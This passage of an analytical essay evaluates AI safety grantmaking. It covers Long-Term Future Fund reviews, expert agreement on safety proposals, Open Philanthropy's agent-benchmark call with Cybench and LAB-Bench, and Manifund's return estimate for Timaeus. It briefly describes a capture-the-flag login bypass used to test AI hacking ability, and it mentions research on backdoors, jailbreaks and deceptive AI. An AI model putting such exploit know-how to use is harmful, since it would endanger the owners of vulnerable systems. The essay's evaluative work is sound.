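Both figures are calculated as if the fund were responsible for every view. But Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, a site where fans pay creators directly, and probably some advertising income. Sempere thought dividing the credit more fairly might raise the cost to about 30 cents per view, which he still considered cheap. On the two-grant assumption, the fund would then be responsible for about 260,000 of the 963,000 views.

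Whether even 8 cents is cheap depends on what a view is worth. Sempere wrote that the deciding question was probably whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, and that this was uncertain and hard to measure. If one view in 100,000 led someone to become a safety researcher, the videos produced nearly ten researchers for about $8,000 each, which would be very cheap. At one in ten million, each researcher would cost about $800,000, and the videos most likely produced none. The view counts don't help to choose between these rates, but a survey asking new researchers how they came into the field might.

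The other published rating was for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism, which was on the April list for $50,000. Sempere does not read Russian and relied mainly on the organiser, who told him that the grant had kept the centre open until 2020 and that the centre had since become self-supporting and moved online, with 100 to 120 registrations a week. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, but noted that the case for the centre's impact was much the same as three years earlier.

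### Track records and mistakes

Sempere noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of thing they proposed did significantly better than the rest. A funder could act on this by letting people start unpaid and paying them once they have shown they can do the work. He said such a policy has tradeoffs. An obvious one is that it favours people who can afford to work for nothing.

His method may also partly explain the pattern. People with a track record usually have a website, a following or a list of publications, so a brief search is more likely to find what they did next. A newcomer who did equally good work might be among the six unknowns. To check this, Sempere would have had to follow up the newcomers as thoroughly as the established grantees.

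Soon afterwards, in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere (2021) estimated that his review contained two significant mistakes and about half a dozen minor ones. (He counted 24 grants, one more than in the table.) If two grants were wrongly classified as successes or failures, both in the same direction, correcting them would move the success rate by almost nine points, a third of the 26-point range that the missing information creates. He also found significant errors in at least three of ten ratings in another of his quick evaluations, which covered prize-winning forum posts. Few evaluators publish their own error rates, and Sempere's suggest that the overall picture is more reliable than the rating of any one grant.

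### Would a second expert agree?

Many of the fund's grants paid for theoretical research, which somebody has to read and judge, whereas views and registrations are easy to count. The fund said that staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would assess the quality of work by three independent researchers, each recommended for $30,000. The institute was on the same list of recommended grants, for $50,000, and one of its researchers had recommended one of the three for funding. Even if the assessors were fully independent, their judgment would be useful only if another competent reader would probably reach the same conclusion.

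Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how often that happens. They needed human judgements as a comparison to test whether AI models can judge safety research. They had a model write 135 research proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores and said how confident they were. Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the two researchers in the other pair.

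The researchers agreed 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards, when chance would give 50%. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that researchers had discussed and still held with strong confidence, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree on these pairs 77% of the time. A stricter comparison, possible for only 50 of the pairs, gives 83%.

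Experts can often tell a clearly better proposal from a clearly worse one, but their rankings of similar proposals are close to random. This makes marginal grants hard to evaluate, because projects just above a funding line usually resemble those just below it.

These figures may understate how well experts would review finished grants. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and a reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. The proposals had also passed several rounds of selection, so they were probably closer in quality than a typical set of applications.

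Time would also settle some of the disagreements. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and traced 23% of the disagreements to different beliefs about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. The results of the research may resolve these. Another 21% came from researchers weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently, and results would not remove those. A further 17% arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, a mistake that slower reading could avoid. A reviewer looking back at a grant therefore has an advantage over the panel that awarded it. But two reviewers who value different things will still rate it differently, and they may both be wrong even when they agree.

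Sempere imagined streamlining and automating reviews like his, using the reports that grantees already submit. AI models could now read thousands of these reports and would be useful for finding the outputs he missed, but they are much less dependable at judging research quality. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the 92 pairs. Most of the others were indistinguishable from chance, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

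Fable 5 did worse when both proposals answered the same question, as all proposals do in a targeted call. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much credit for answering the question closely, although the instructions told them not to. In a targeted call, such a model might reward the applicants who repeat the call's wording most faithfully.

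Small changes to the instructions can also change how harshly a model judges, so an evaluator could make the same set of grants look good or bad by rewording one prompt. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, recognised only 5% of the proposals that experts considered unsound. A more aggressive prompt raised this to 56%, but the model also rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals.

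Models do better when the target is countable. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that learned from citation data to predict which papers would have more impact, including papers from later years and from fields not in its training data. A funder could use such a model to estimate citations early, though citations are limited evidence.

### What would count against hits-based giving?

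Sempere put the fund's success rate at 30 to 40%, somewhat lower than his table implies, and found it intuitively disappointing. He also thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk, since hits-based funders expect many projects to fail. Someone could use the same table to argue that the fund succeeded too often and was playing safe. The success rate can't count against the fund if any rate can be read favorably, whether as a sign of boldness or of skill.

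The success rate is the wrong test of hits-based giving, which depends on the size of the successes. Suppose two funds each make 23 grants of $35,000, spending $805,000. In the first, 11 grants succeed and produce $70,000 of benefit each, for a total of $770,000, slightly less than the fund spent. The second has only one success, a rate of 4%, but that grant produces $4 million of benefit, about five times what the fund spent. Sempere's top category has no upper limit, so it could include both a $4 million success and a $40,000 one, and readers can't distinguish these funds using his table.

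A long run of grants without a hit counts against a hits-based funder, but how long the run must be depends on how often the funder expected a hit. If it expected one grant in ten to be a hit, the chance of seeing none in 23 grants was only about 9%, so seeing none would be a serious warning. If it expected one in 50, the chance was 63%, so seeing none would be almost no evidence against it. At that rate, the chance of seeing none falls below 5% only after about 150 grants. This test can't be applied to a funder that never states the rate it expects or how large a success must be to count as a hit, because it can always say that a hit is still to come.

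Sometimes that will be true, as the slow start of MATS suggests. Funders therefore need to name a date as well as a rate.

A hits-based funder can excuse the failure of a project that might have achieved something very large, but not the failure to hold a routine workshop. Distinguishing these cases requires judging projects by what people knew at the start, and researchers disagree about that as well. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, wanted to celebrate people who had pursued ambitious safety research that didn't work out, even where others could see at the time that it would lead nowhere. Another researcher, posting as Buck, replied that he would rather praise only bets that had looked worthwhile in advance. He thought mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how neural networks compute their answers, had probably been bad for the field overall because of what its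 researchers could have done instead. Braun had planned to list examples but didn't, because he was uncomfortable choosing them without more careful analysis.

A written record from the time of the award would make those decisions easier, and the fund's 2019 write-ups provide part of one. Habryka described his hopes and worries about several grants. For the Harry Potter books, he said the weakest part of his argument was that he knew little about the team. If he had also estimated the chance of a very large success and described what one would look like, Sempere could have checked the hits-based defence against the fund's own forecasts.

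## Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for tests of AI agents: use by developers and governments

Citations and an outsider's ratings don't show whether anyone responsible for a powerful AI system has used what a grant paid for. For one targeted call, there is enough public evidence to check this. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy asked for new benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI models. About a year later, a US government institute was evaluating models that companies had not yet released, using two of the tests that Open Philanthropy credits to this call.

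### A shortage of hard tests

Open Philanthropy called for tests of AI agents, meaning large language models joined to a program that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as running a command or opening a web page, and reports the results back so that the model can choose again. It argued that existing benchmarks could not settle how much agents would soon be able to do. Most consisted of self-contained questions for a chatbot, and the few that tested agents mostly used games or small errands, such as looking up a fact online. Even if an agent got a perfect score on those, experts would still disagree about whether it could replace a professional or carry out a serious attack. In slides for applicants, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, staff described the kind of test it was calling for as "especially neglected among evaluations".

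The staff looked for three properties, which they called the three Cs. The first was construct validity, meaning that a good score should reflect a real ability outside the test. The hardest tasks also had to be consequential, which in practice meant work that would take an expert a few hours or more. Finally, scores had to rise on a continuous scale, so that people would see models improving before they mastered the test. Benchmarks that met these criteria could be expensive to run, rely on human graders or have only ten or twenty tasks. Open Philanthropy expected to pay $300,000 to $3 million per project, and it had made $25 million in grants when it closed the call in July 2024.

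| Recipient | Award | Subject of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | $2,946,250 | Biology research and development |
| Stanford University | $2,937,000 | Cybersecurity |
| New York University | $2,077,350 | Cyber operations |
| University of Maryland | $1,721,079 | Cybersecurity |
| Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | Evaluating, replicating and conducting research |
| Princeton University | $1,045,620 | Software engineering |
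| University of Illinois | $800,000 | Hacking |
| Carnegie Mellon University | $547,452 | Web-based office work |

These eight awards add up to $13.8 million, a little over half the total. Four of them, worth $7.5 million, funded tests of hacking, and Open Philanthropy described the New York project in much the same terms as the Stanford one. Backing several teams is sensible when any of them might fail, but a fourth hacking test probably adds less than the first. An evaluator would want to know which of the four Open Philanthropy would have left out if its budget had been smaller.

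The $25 million is also not quite the final figure. In April 2025, nine months after the call closed, Daniel Kang, who leads the Illinois project, received another $265,000. Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks* credits that award to the 2023 call as well. (Good Ventures is a foundation that pays for grants Open Philanthropy recommends.)

### Two tests and the people who ran them

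The Stanford test, Cybench, uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system to find a hidden string of text, the flag. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) took 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions and noted how long the first human team needed to solve each one, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours.

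One challenge is a website that requires a username, a password and several one-time codes. The agent gets a copy of the site's code. One file contains a working username and password, and another has a bug that makes the site accept the value "true" instead of a correct code. The agent has to find both mistakes, write a request that exploits them and submit the flag that the site then reveals. Grading needs no judgement, because the flag is either right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues also broke each challenge into smaller questions to give partial credit, as Open Philanthropy had suggested in its call. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the challenges in one attempt without these questions. None of the eight models solved a challenge that had taken the first human team to solve it more than 11 minutes.

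FutureHouse, a nonprofit that aims to automate scientific research, made the other test, *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024). It has 2,457 questions in eight categories, covering practical tasks such as manipulating DNA sequences and finding the fault in a laboratory procedure. LAB-Bench fits the call less well than Cybench because its questions are multiple-choice. The call excluded benchmarks that only had a model reply to a prompt with text, although a footnote allowed such questions if the team tested agents on them.

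In the autumn of 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it, and they published the results in November (US AISI and UK AISI 2024). The American team gave the model ten attempts at each Cybench challenge. It solved 32.5% of the challenges at least once, while the best older model solved 35%. On five categories of LAB-Bench, it did slightly better than human experts on DNA and protein sequences, roughly matched them at reading tables, and did clearly worse on the other three. The model had programming tools for only two of the five categories, so the Americans tested it as a chatbot rather than an agent on most of the benchmark.

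A month later, the institutes published similar tests of OpenAI's o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that o1 solved 45% of the Cybench challenges in ten attempts. Experts from the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency read records of the attempts and judged how realistic the challenges were. US AISI also ran LAB-Bench on o1.

In February 2025 Coefficient Giving opened a successor call for better evaluations of what AI can do, separate from its $40 million call for technical safety research. In it, Coefficient Giving cited the two joint reports as evidence of progress and wrote that both institutes had used LAB-Bench and Cybench. But all the published results on those two benchmarks came from the American institute. The British institute's cyber results came from a different set of 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and it did not publish its biology findings on Claude.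 An evaluator who relied on Coefficient Giving's account would therefore count one more government user than the reports show.

Developers also used Cybench. AI companies describe their tests of a new model in a document known as a system card, and Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in early 2026, has a section on Cybench. LAB-Bench is now in Inspect Evals, an open library of tests hosted by the UK government, and the library's *LAB-Bench* page gives commands that anyone can use to run it. This makes the test easier to use, but it is not evidence that anyone has used it.

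By September 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting Cybench results. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports the models' hacking abilities on four other tests: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. The card's table of contents doesn't list LAB-Bench, and the six life sciences tests it does list all have other names.

### Named, routine or decisive

It helps to sort uptake of a test into three grades. At the lowest, someone has named the test in a published report or run it once. At the next, an organisation routinely runs it on successive models. At the highest, a result has changed a decision, for example by leading a developer to delay or cancel a release or add a safeguard.

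Cybench reached the middle grade. The US institute ran it on two models in succession, and Anthropic published scores for at least four of its own models. LAB-Bench clearly reached the lowest grade. The US institute's two runs suggest that it was approaching the middle grade, though two reports a month apart are weak evidence of routine use.

No public evidence shows that either test reached the highest grade. In both joint reports, the institutes told readers not to take the results as a sign of whether a model was safe or appropriate to release. They also shared early findings with the companies before release, so a Cybench score could have influenced someone, though only the people involved would know.

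The September 2026 system card gives an idea of what stronger evidence looks like. Anthropic wrote that because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking, it had chosen a wider safety margin for the filters that block dangerous requests, so they would keep blocking some harmless ones. Anthropic tied this decision, which had a clear downside, to the model's measured abilities, but did not say which test had mattered. If all four tests supported the same conclusion, the company would probably have made the same choice without any one of them. A funder that had paid for one of the four could not claim the decision as its own result. To find out how much a test mattered, an evaluator could ask the people who set the margin whether they would have chosen differently without its score.

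There are some clues about what the US institute would have done without Cybench. In both joint reports, it also used MLAgentBench, a public test of machine learning engineering that is older than the call and that Open Philanthropy had given as an example of what it wanted. The institute was evidently willing to use suitable public tests regardless of who had funded them. For hacking, Zhang and colleagues list two alternatives, which take their challenges from high-school and university competitions. Many of these challenges were also old enough for models to have seen the solutions in training. Without Cybench, the institute would therefore probably still have published a hacking score, but from an easier and less trustworthy test, so the benefit of Cybench was its improvement over that test.

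### Did the awards pay for the tests?

According to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*, the Stanford award dates from July 2024. The Cybench paper appeared in August. By then, its 27 authors had selected 40 challenges, checked that each could be solved, built an agent and used it to test several models. They cannot have done most of that in a month. Cybench shouldn't count as a result of the award under the rule that excluded Stefano Ermon's 2015 paper from the Future of Life Institute's results.

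But a call can affect research long before a grant is awarded. The 2023 call opened nine months before the Cybench paper appeared. Percy Liang, who led the Stanford project and whose group had also won a grant in the 2015 call, had commented on a draft of the 2023 call, so he knew even earlier what the funder wanted. Some of Cybench's challenges come from a 2024 competition, so the team was still gathering material after the call opened. A research group that expects a grant may start work early and use other money until it arrives. If the Stanford team did this, the call led to Cybench even though the award came too late to pay for most of it.

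It is also possible that Stanford would have built the test without the grant. Funders naturally ask for advice from people already thinking about a problem, who are also the most likely to work on it without a grant. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins Cybersecurity Prize*, Cybench came out of a collaboration between two of the university's research centres, so it had other institutional support. The July award may mainly have paid for the team's later work.

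The acknowledgements don't settle this. Zhang and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for funding the work, but they do so in a version that includes results for o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, so they might have added the thanks after the first version. The date of Stanford's application and the start date in the grant agreement would be more informative, and Open Philanthropy has both.

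The order of events is more favourable to the funder in the case of LAB-Bench. Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* dates the award to March 2024, four months before the test came out. The record doesn't name LAB-Bench, but the purpose matches, and the funder confirmed in 2025 that the test came from the call. But FutureHouse would probably have built a test like this without the grant, perhaps a smaller or later one. It exists to automate science, so it needs to know how well its systems do science, and Rodriques introduced LAB-Bench as a way for FutureHouse to measure progress towards that goal.

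The two awards total $5.9 million, just under a quarter of the $25 million. The share that produced useful work may be higher, because the funder wrote in 2025 that evaluators had used other tasks from the call privately and that more benchmarks were on the way. The funder chose these two as its public examples, presumably because they had done well, so they may not be typical. Judging the whole call would require tracing every award in the same way, including those that never led to a published test.

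### Eighteen months of useful life

Cybench became saturated about a year and a half after its paper appeared, meaning that models scored too high on the test for it to be used to distinguish between them.

| Model | Tested by | Challenges solved per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 version | Stanford | 17.5% |
| The same model | US institute | 25.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | US institute | 26.5% |
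| OpenAI o1, December 2024 | US institute | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Anthropic | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Anthropic | 100% |

The testers used different set-ups, so some of the rise does not come from better models. The first two rows show the same model, which scored eight points higher after the US institute fixed faulty challenges and allowed up to 100 steps instead of Stanford's 15. But changes in set-up do not explain the climb from 35% to 100%. When a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, also solved every challenge on every attempt, Anthropic judged the test saturated.

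Cybench scores were coarse even before that. The benchmark has 40 challenges, each worth 2.5 percentage points, so the gap between 32.5% and 35% in the November 2024 report was a single challenge. The US institute put that gap within the margin of error.

The test was useful only briefly, but this looks less like a failure of the grant given that the British institute, which had its own specialists and kept many of its challenges private, had the same problem at about the same time. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the institute's main set of hacking tests. The institute then reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising longer attacks. The speed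 of AI progress is therefore the more likely cause.

Whether 18 months was long enough depends on what people learned in that time. Open Philanthropy had hoped that benchmark results would help experts agree. If agents did well, sceptics should become more open to the idea that AI could soon automate whole professions or cause a catastrophe, and if agents did badly, worried experts should become a little less worried. By that standard, the rise in Cybench scores from 17.5% to 100% could be the benchmark's most useful result, but only if sceptics had accepted beforehand that it measured something important. As a reason for doubt, the call cited a 2022 forecasting tournament in which sceptical and worried experts made the same predictions about scores on older benchmarks but still disagreed about the danger. An evaluator could have asked a group of experts in 2024 what Cybench score would change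 their minds, and gone back to them in 2026.

A sceptic could accept the test and still reasonably be unmoved by a perfect score. Coefficient Giving said in the 2025 call that Cybench measures a precursor of the most dangerous hacking abilities. It does not test whether a model can find elite zero-day vulnerabilities, which are serious flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. LAB-Bench also covers general laboratory skills, and the US institute noted that its biology tests did not examine knowledge of weapons.

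Tests like these can only rule out a danger. In 2024, a model that failed every challenge needing more than a couple of hours of human work was unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated attack. Once a model solves every challenge, the tests no longer provide that reassurance, but they don't show that the model is dangerous either. The 2025 call therefore asked for tasks that would take world-class experts days, so that a high score would itself be strong evidence of serious risk. One result was a $3.39 million gift to the University of California, Berkeley, which Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* describes as paying for a test of every stage of a cyber-attack. The money covers three years, twice as long as Cybench stayed useful, so the team will have to design tasks well beyond what models could do when it started.

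In early 2025, the funder listed LAB-Bench as saturated or close to it, because Claude had matched or beaten human experts in two of the five categories the Americans tested. But a model can match experts without saturating a benchmark, and models still had plenty of room to improve in the other three categories. A year later, *LABBench2* (Laurent, 2026) introduced a replacement from Edison Scientific, a company that also wants to automate discovery. The FutureHouse award was for two years from March 2024, so it may have paid for some of the work on the new version too.

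### Counting harm

By funding benchmarks, Open Philanthropy might also have helped to create the capable agents it was worried about. In 2024 one critic pointed out that at least two of the awards had gone to professors who were building agents themselves. Karthik Narasimhan, who led the Princeton project, describes his goal as building intelligent agents. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon had co-founded All Hands AI, the company behind OpenDevin, an open-source agent for developing software.

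Open Philanthropy had considered this risk. It barred proposals whose main aim was to build a better agent. Teams still had to build or adapt an agent to measure what agents do, but staff told applicants that they expected most of the effort to go into measurement. Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer but thought the benefits were greater. Before going ahead, she sent a survey to 47 senior people working on catastrophic risks from AI. Of the 30 who answered, 25 were in favour or leaned in favour, four had no idea and one leaned against.

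Some of them had reservations. Oliver Habryka, the Long-Term Future Fund manager, leaned in favour but said it depended on how much research into cutting-edge agents the money would pay for. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was one of the four who had no idea. He thought the tests might create a false sense of security, and he doubted that anyone had a workable plan for what to do when a model turned out to be dangerous.

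One commenter replied to the critic's post that a funder can reasonably pay for the useful part of a researcher's work even if the rest is harmful, especially when the useful part is a benchmark, because it is unusually easy to check whether the researcher delivered one. They conceded that a benchmark can speed up research by giving developers a target, but expected that developers would otherwise have aimed at some other test. Another commenter thought $1.5 million was probably too much to spend if it brought one more academic into AI safety within a year, but almost certainly worth it if it brought ten.

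The Princeton and Carnegie Mellon awards total $1.6 million, about 6% of the $25 million, so these two grants could have directly funded at most that much agent building. The larger risk is probably the one conceded in the reply, that developers train their models to do well on a public test. That risk applies to every award. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that publishing Cybench and its agent might hasten the development of stronger hacking agents, but they argued that similar tools were already available and that defenders and regulators needed the evidence. LAB-Bench was intended from the start partly to help build more capable AI.

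Private tests are one way to look for this effect. Suppose that over two years models' scores rise from 20% to 90% on a public benchmark, but only from 20% to 60% on private challenges of the same difficulty. The gap would suggest that the models had seen the public answers or practised on very similar problems. The British institute tried a comparison like this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and found slightly lower scores on its private challenges, but it had too few of them to be confident in the difference.

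This method is better at detecting whether a benchmark has been spoiled than whether it has caused harm. Memorising the answers to Cybench doesn't make a model more dangerous. If the benchmark had led developers to train models that were better at hacking in general, scores on the private challenges would have risen too, and the gap would have been small. To find that kind of harm, an evaluator would have to ask developers whether they had used Cybench when choosing what to train on, or compare progress at hacking with progress at a similar skill that had no popular benchmark. Neither would give a precise answer, because developers have reasons not to disclose this and no two skills are exactly alike.

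Even a rough estimate of how much Cybench sped up dangerous hacking ability could be compared with its benefits, because both can largely be measured in time. If Cybench led developers to add safeguards two months earlier but also brought dangerous hacking ability forward by two weeks, the net gain would be about six weeks. If it changed no decisions and did no other good, bringing that ability forward by even a day would make it harmful on balance.

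## Manifund's early grants: later funding as a sign of success

Evaluators can check who uses a benchmark such as Cybench. A new research group may produce nothing developers can use for years, but it will have a fundraising record much sooner. Manifund has made the most explicit attempt in AI safety to treat later fundraising as evidence that early grants succeeded.

Manifund's AI safety programme uses regranting, in which a donor gives budgets to several experts, called regrantors, who each decide what to fund. Manifund (2023) credited the model to the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, and planned to give away about $2 million in the second half of 2023. Regrantors write a public explanation of each grant. Manifund checks that the grant is legal and fits its mission, and it expected most grants to go through within two weeks of a first conversation. Nobody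 names the problems in advance, so this isn't a targeted call.

### From a six-month project to a $160 million grant

In August 2023, four regrantors gave $143,200 to Jesse Hoogland and a few colleagues for six months' work on "developmental interpretability". The idea was to watch a neural network while it learns, look for points where new internal structure abruptly forms, and use these to understand the finished network. In their original proposal on Manifund, the researchers expected six months to be enough to tell whether the approach was viable.

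The team launched as Timaeus that October. Later that autumn it received about $455,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other donors. Of this, $426,000 came from the fund's own round and $29,400 from Lightspeed Grants, a separate panel also funded by Tallinn (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) describes what happened next. Coefficient Giving made two larger grants to Timaeus in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million. The second roughly matches Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025), which records a grant of $1,557,000 in January 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, a new nonprofit it founded with staff leaving the UK's AISI. Resolution hopes to use AI to speed up theoretical and experimental work on alignment. In July 2026 Coefficient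 Giving committed $160 million to Resolution. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), the funder's chief executive called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

### The 53-fold return

Manifund asked what the first donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. It credited Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divided this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. This gives a 53-fold return, which would turn the regrantors' $143,000 into $7.6 million. Manifund had spent a total of $5.2 million on regranting by then, so it concluded that this one grant would more than repay the whole programme.

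That conclusion depends on counting money that Resolution may never receive. Resolution described the grant as a base of $108 million plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Twenty per cent of the base is $21.6 million, which gives a return of 36 times and a stake of about $5.15 million. The claim to have repaid the programme therefore narrowly fails, though rounding could change the result. Manifund's public ledger of grants, *Where regrantors give*, lists the programme's total as $5.1 million.

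The 20% share makes a bigger difference.

| Share of Resolution credited to Timaeus | Regrantors' stake, counting all $160 million | Regrantors' stake, counting only the $108 million base |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.8 million | $2.6 million |
| 20% (Manifund's figure) | $7.6 million | $5.15 million |
| 50% | $19.1 million | $12.9 million |

Manifund considers 20% conservative because roughly half the founding team came from Timaeus. Resolution named seven founders when it launched, four of them from Timaeus. But counting founders doesn't show who attracted the money. The research directors report to Geoffrey Irving, previously AISI's chief scientist, and Manifund chose a figure well below half in case he deserved much of the credit. If the full grant is counted, the stake repays the programme as long as Timaeus's share is at least 14%. An evaluator could ask Coefficient Giving what it would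 have offered Irving's group alone. If it would have offered $130 million, Timaeus added $30 million, or 19% of the grant.

The startup comparison also requires assuming that the same share is sold each time, because otherwise the ratio of the sums raised would not measure growth in value. A startup that raises $600,000 by selling a tenth of itself is valued at $6 million. If it later raises $32 million for another tenth, it is valued at $320 million, which is 53 times as much. Manifund treated each year's donations as one sale and assumed that Timaeus sold the same fraction of its "impact equity" every year.

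But selling new shares also shrinks earlier owners' percentage, and Manifund's calculation leaves this out. Timaeus raised money in each of the three years after 2023. If it sold a tenth each time, the first donors would keep 73% of their original percentage (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and their $7.6 million stake would fall to $5.6 million. If it sold a fifth each time, they would keep 51%, and the stake would fall to $3.9 million, well short of the $5.2 million needed to break even. Even with the conditional money included, the programme breaks even only if Timaeus sold no more than about 12% a year.

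Nobody bought a share of Timaeus, so there is no recorded fraction to use, and the fraction may have changed over time. Coefficient Giving is initially Resolution's only funder, so its funding arguably corresponds to a much larger fraction of the organisation than the 2023 donations did. If that fraction is twice as large, the return halves, even before any dilution.

### What another funder's money shows

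Even a correct multiple would not measure how successful an early grant was. Investors pay for a share of future profits, while grantmakers cover the cost of work whose benefits have not yet appeared. Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, pay well above nonprofit norms and buy a great deal of computing power. A team of theorists with equally good ideas and lower costs would have raised less, so by this measure its early donors would appear to have chosen worse.

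Coefficient Giving could also have spent the $160 million on something else. As with the projects that Amodei championed in 2015, the benefit is only how much better Resolution does than the grants it displaced. That difference may be large, because Coefficient Giving has had few good applications to fill some critical gaps. But the startup calculation includes the whole $160 million, when only an unknown part of it should count.

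Investors normally compare a return with the market's. Coefficient Giving's commitments in technical safety and related areas were on course to be about six times as large in 2026 as in 2024, so many organisations that survived those years probably raised much more at the end than at the start. Dividing Manifund's return of 53 by six to adjust for this growth gives about nine. The adjustment is rough because Manifund's calculation starts a year earlier and the Resolution grant is itself part of the growth.

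The later funders also may not have decided independently. Hoogland said the public grant let other funders see who was backing the work, and he was "pretty sure" that it played a significant role in getting the later money. Manifund likewise thought that its regrantors' comments had probably helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund can fairly count this as a benefit of its grant, but the more the grant influenced later funders, the less their decisions independently confirm that it was wise.

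The funders overlapped in other ways. Evan Hubinger, who gave most of the regrantors' money, had mentored Hoogland at MATS, and Ryan Kidd, another of the four regrantors, runs MATS. Both grants in autumn 2023 came from Tallinn's money. AISI gave Timaeus grants before some AISI staff began working with the group, and Coefficient Giving had been funding Timaeus since early 2025. The five or six funding decisions were therefore not all independent judgements.

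Funders can also hold back when they expect others to give. Manifund describes a game of "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for someone else to pay. A commenter on Manifund's post recalled grantmakers at the Survival and Flourishing Fund writing that they were less likely to support a project if they expected Coefficient Giving to do so. The fund also set its 2023 amounts after seeing those from Lightspeed Grants, to avoid giving applicants too much in total. A small later grant, or none, may mean that a funder thought someone else would fund the project.

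The best reply to these doubts is that each funder had more evidence than the last. In 2023 the regrantors had a plan and some personal knowledge of the team. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's six recommenders then estimated how much good additional money would do for each applicant, and discussed their disagreements. By 2025 funders could read the team's papers. By 2026 Coefficient Giving could look at nearly three years of work and knew that several senior researchers were willing to stake their careers on the merger. A funder who starts with a good impression can still say no, and has more reason to investigate carefully when the sum is $160 million. Resolution reported that only six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant, but Coefficient Giving could already draw on Timaeus's earlier work to assess that half of the organisation.

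So later funding is some evidence of quality, but it is weak evidence about what any particular grant achieved, as a second Manifund project by Timaeus shows. The group asked for $670,000 to do four pieces of research and received $80,680. It explained in its *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* that, because of the shortfall and changing priorities, it had not tried to complete all four.

The work on whether training favours simple solutions, and what this means for deceptive AI, led to a position paper and contributed to a 2026 conference paper. A project on better ways to test models ended without its main results being published, partly because other researchers had taken up the key ideas. Some of the remaining work went into a paper that AISI funded. Timaeus did not build the planned detector for backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model), but someone else completed a similar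 project. Timaeus did not start the fourth project, on a type of jailbreak, but later studied related questions.

This is a fairly ordinary research record, and it is useful to an evaluator. But the startup method would give these donors a high return too, because their grantee later became part of Resolution. The method credits every early donor to an organisation with a share of its later fundraising, whatever that donor's money paid for.

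### Would Timaeus have existed anyway?

A year before the 53-fold calculation, Manifund's staff had already considered what would have happened without its grants. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, reviewed several of the programme's grants soon after joining Manifund and described his judgments as low-confidence opinions. He thought the Timaeus grant had gone well because Timaeus had published numerous papers, given talks at three leading AI companies and, in his view, shown that its approach was worth pursuing. But he thought Timaeus would probably have received its later funding without Manifund.

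The dates support him. Before posting its proposal on Manifund, the team had sent similar but broader requests to Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the two sources of the $455,000, so it wasn't relying on the regrantors to find its next funder.

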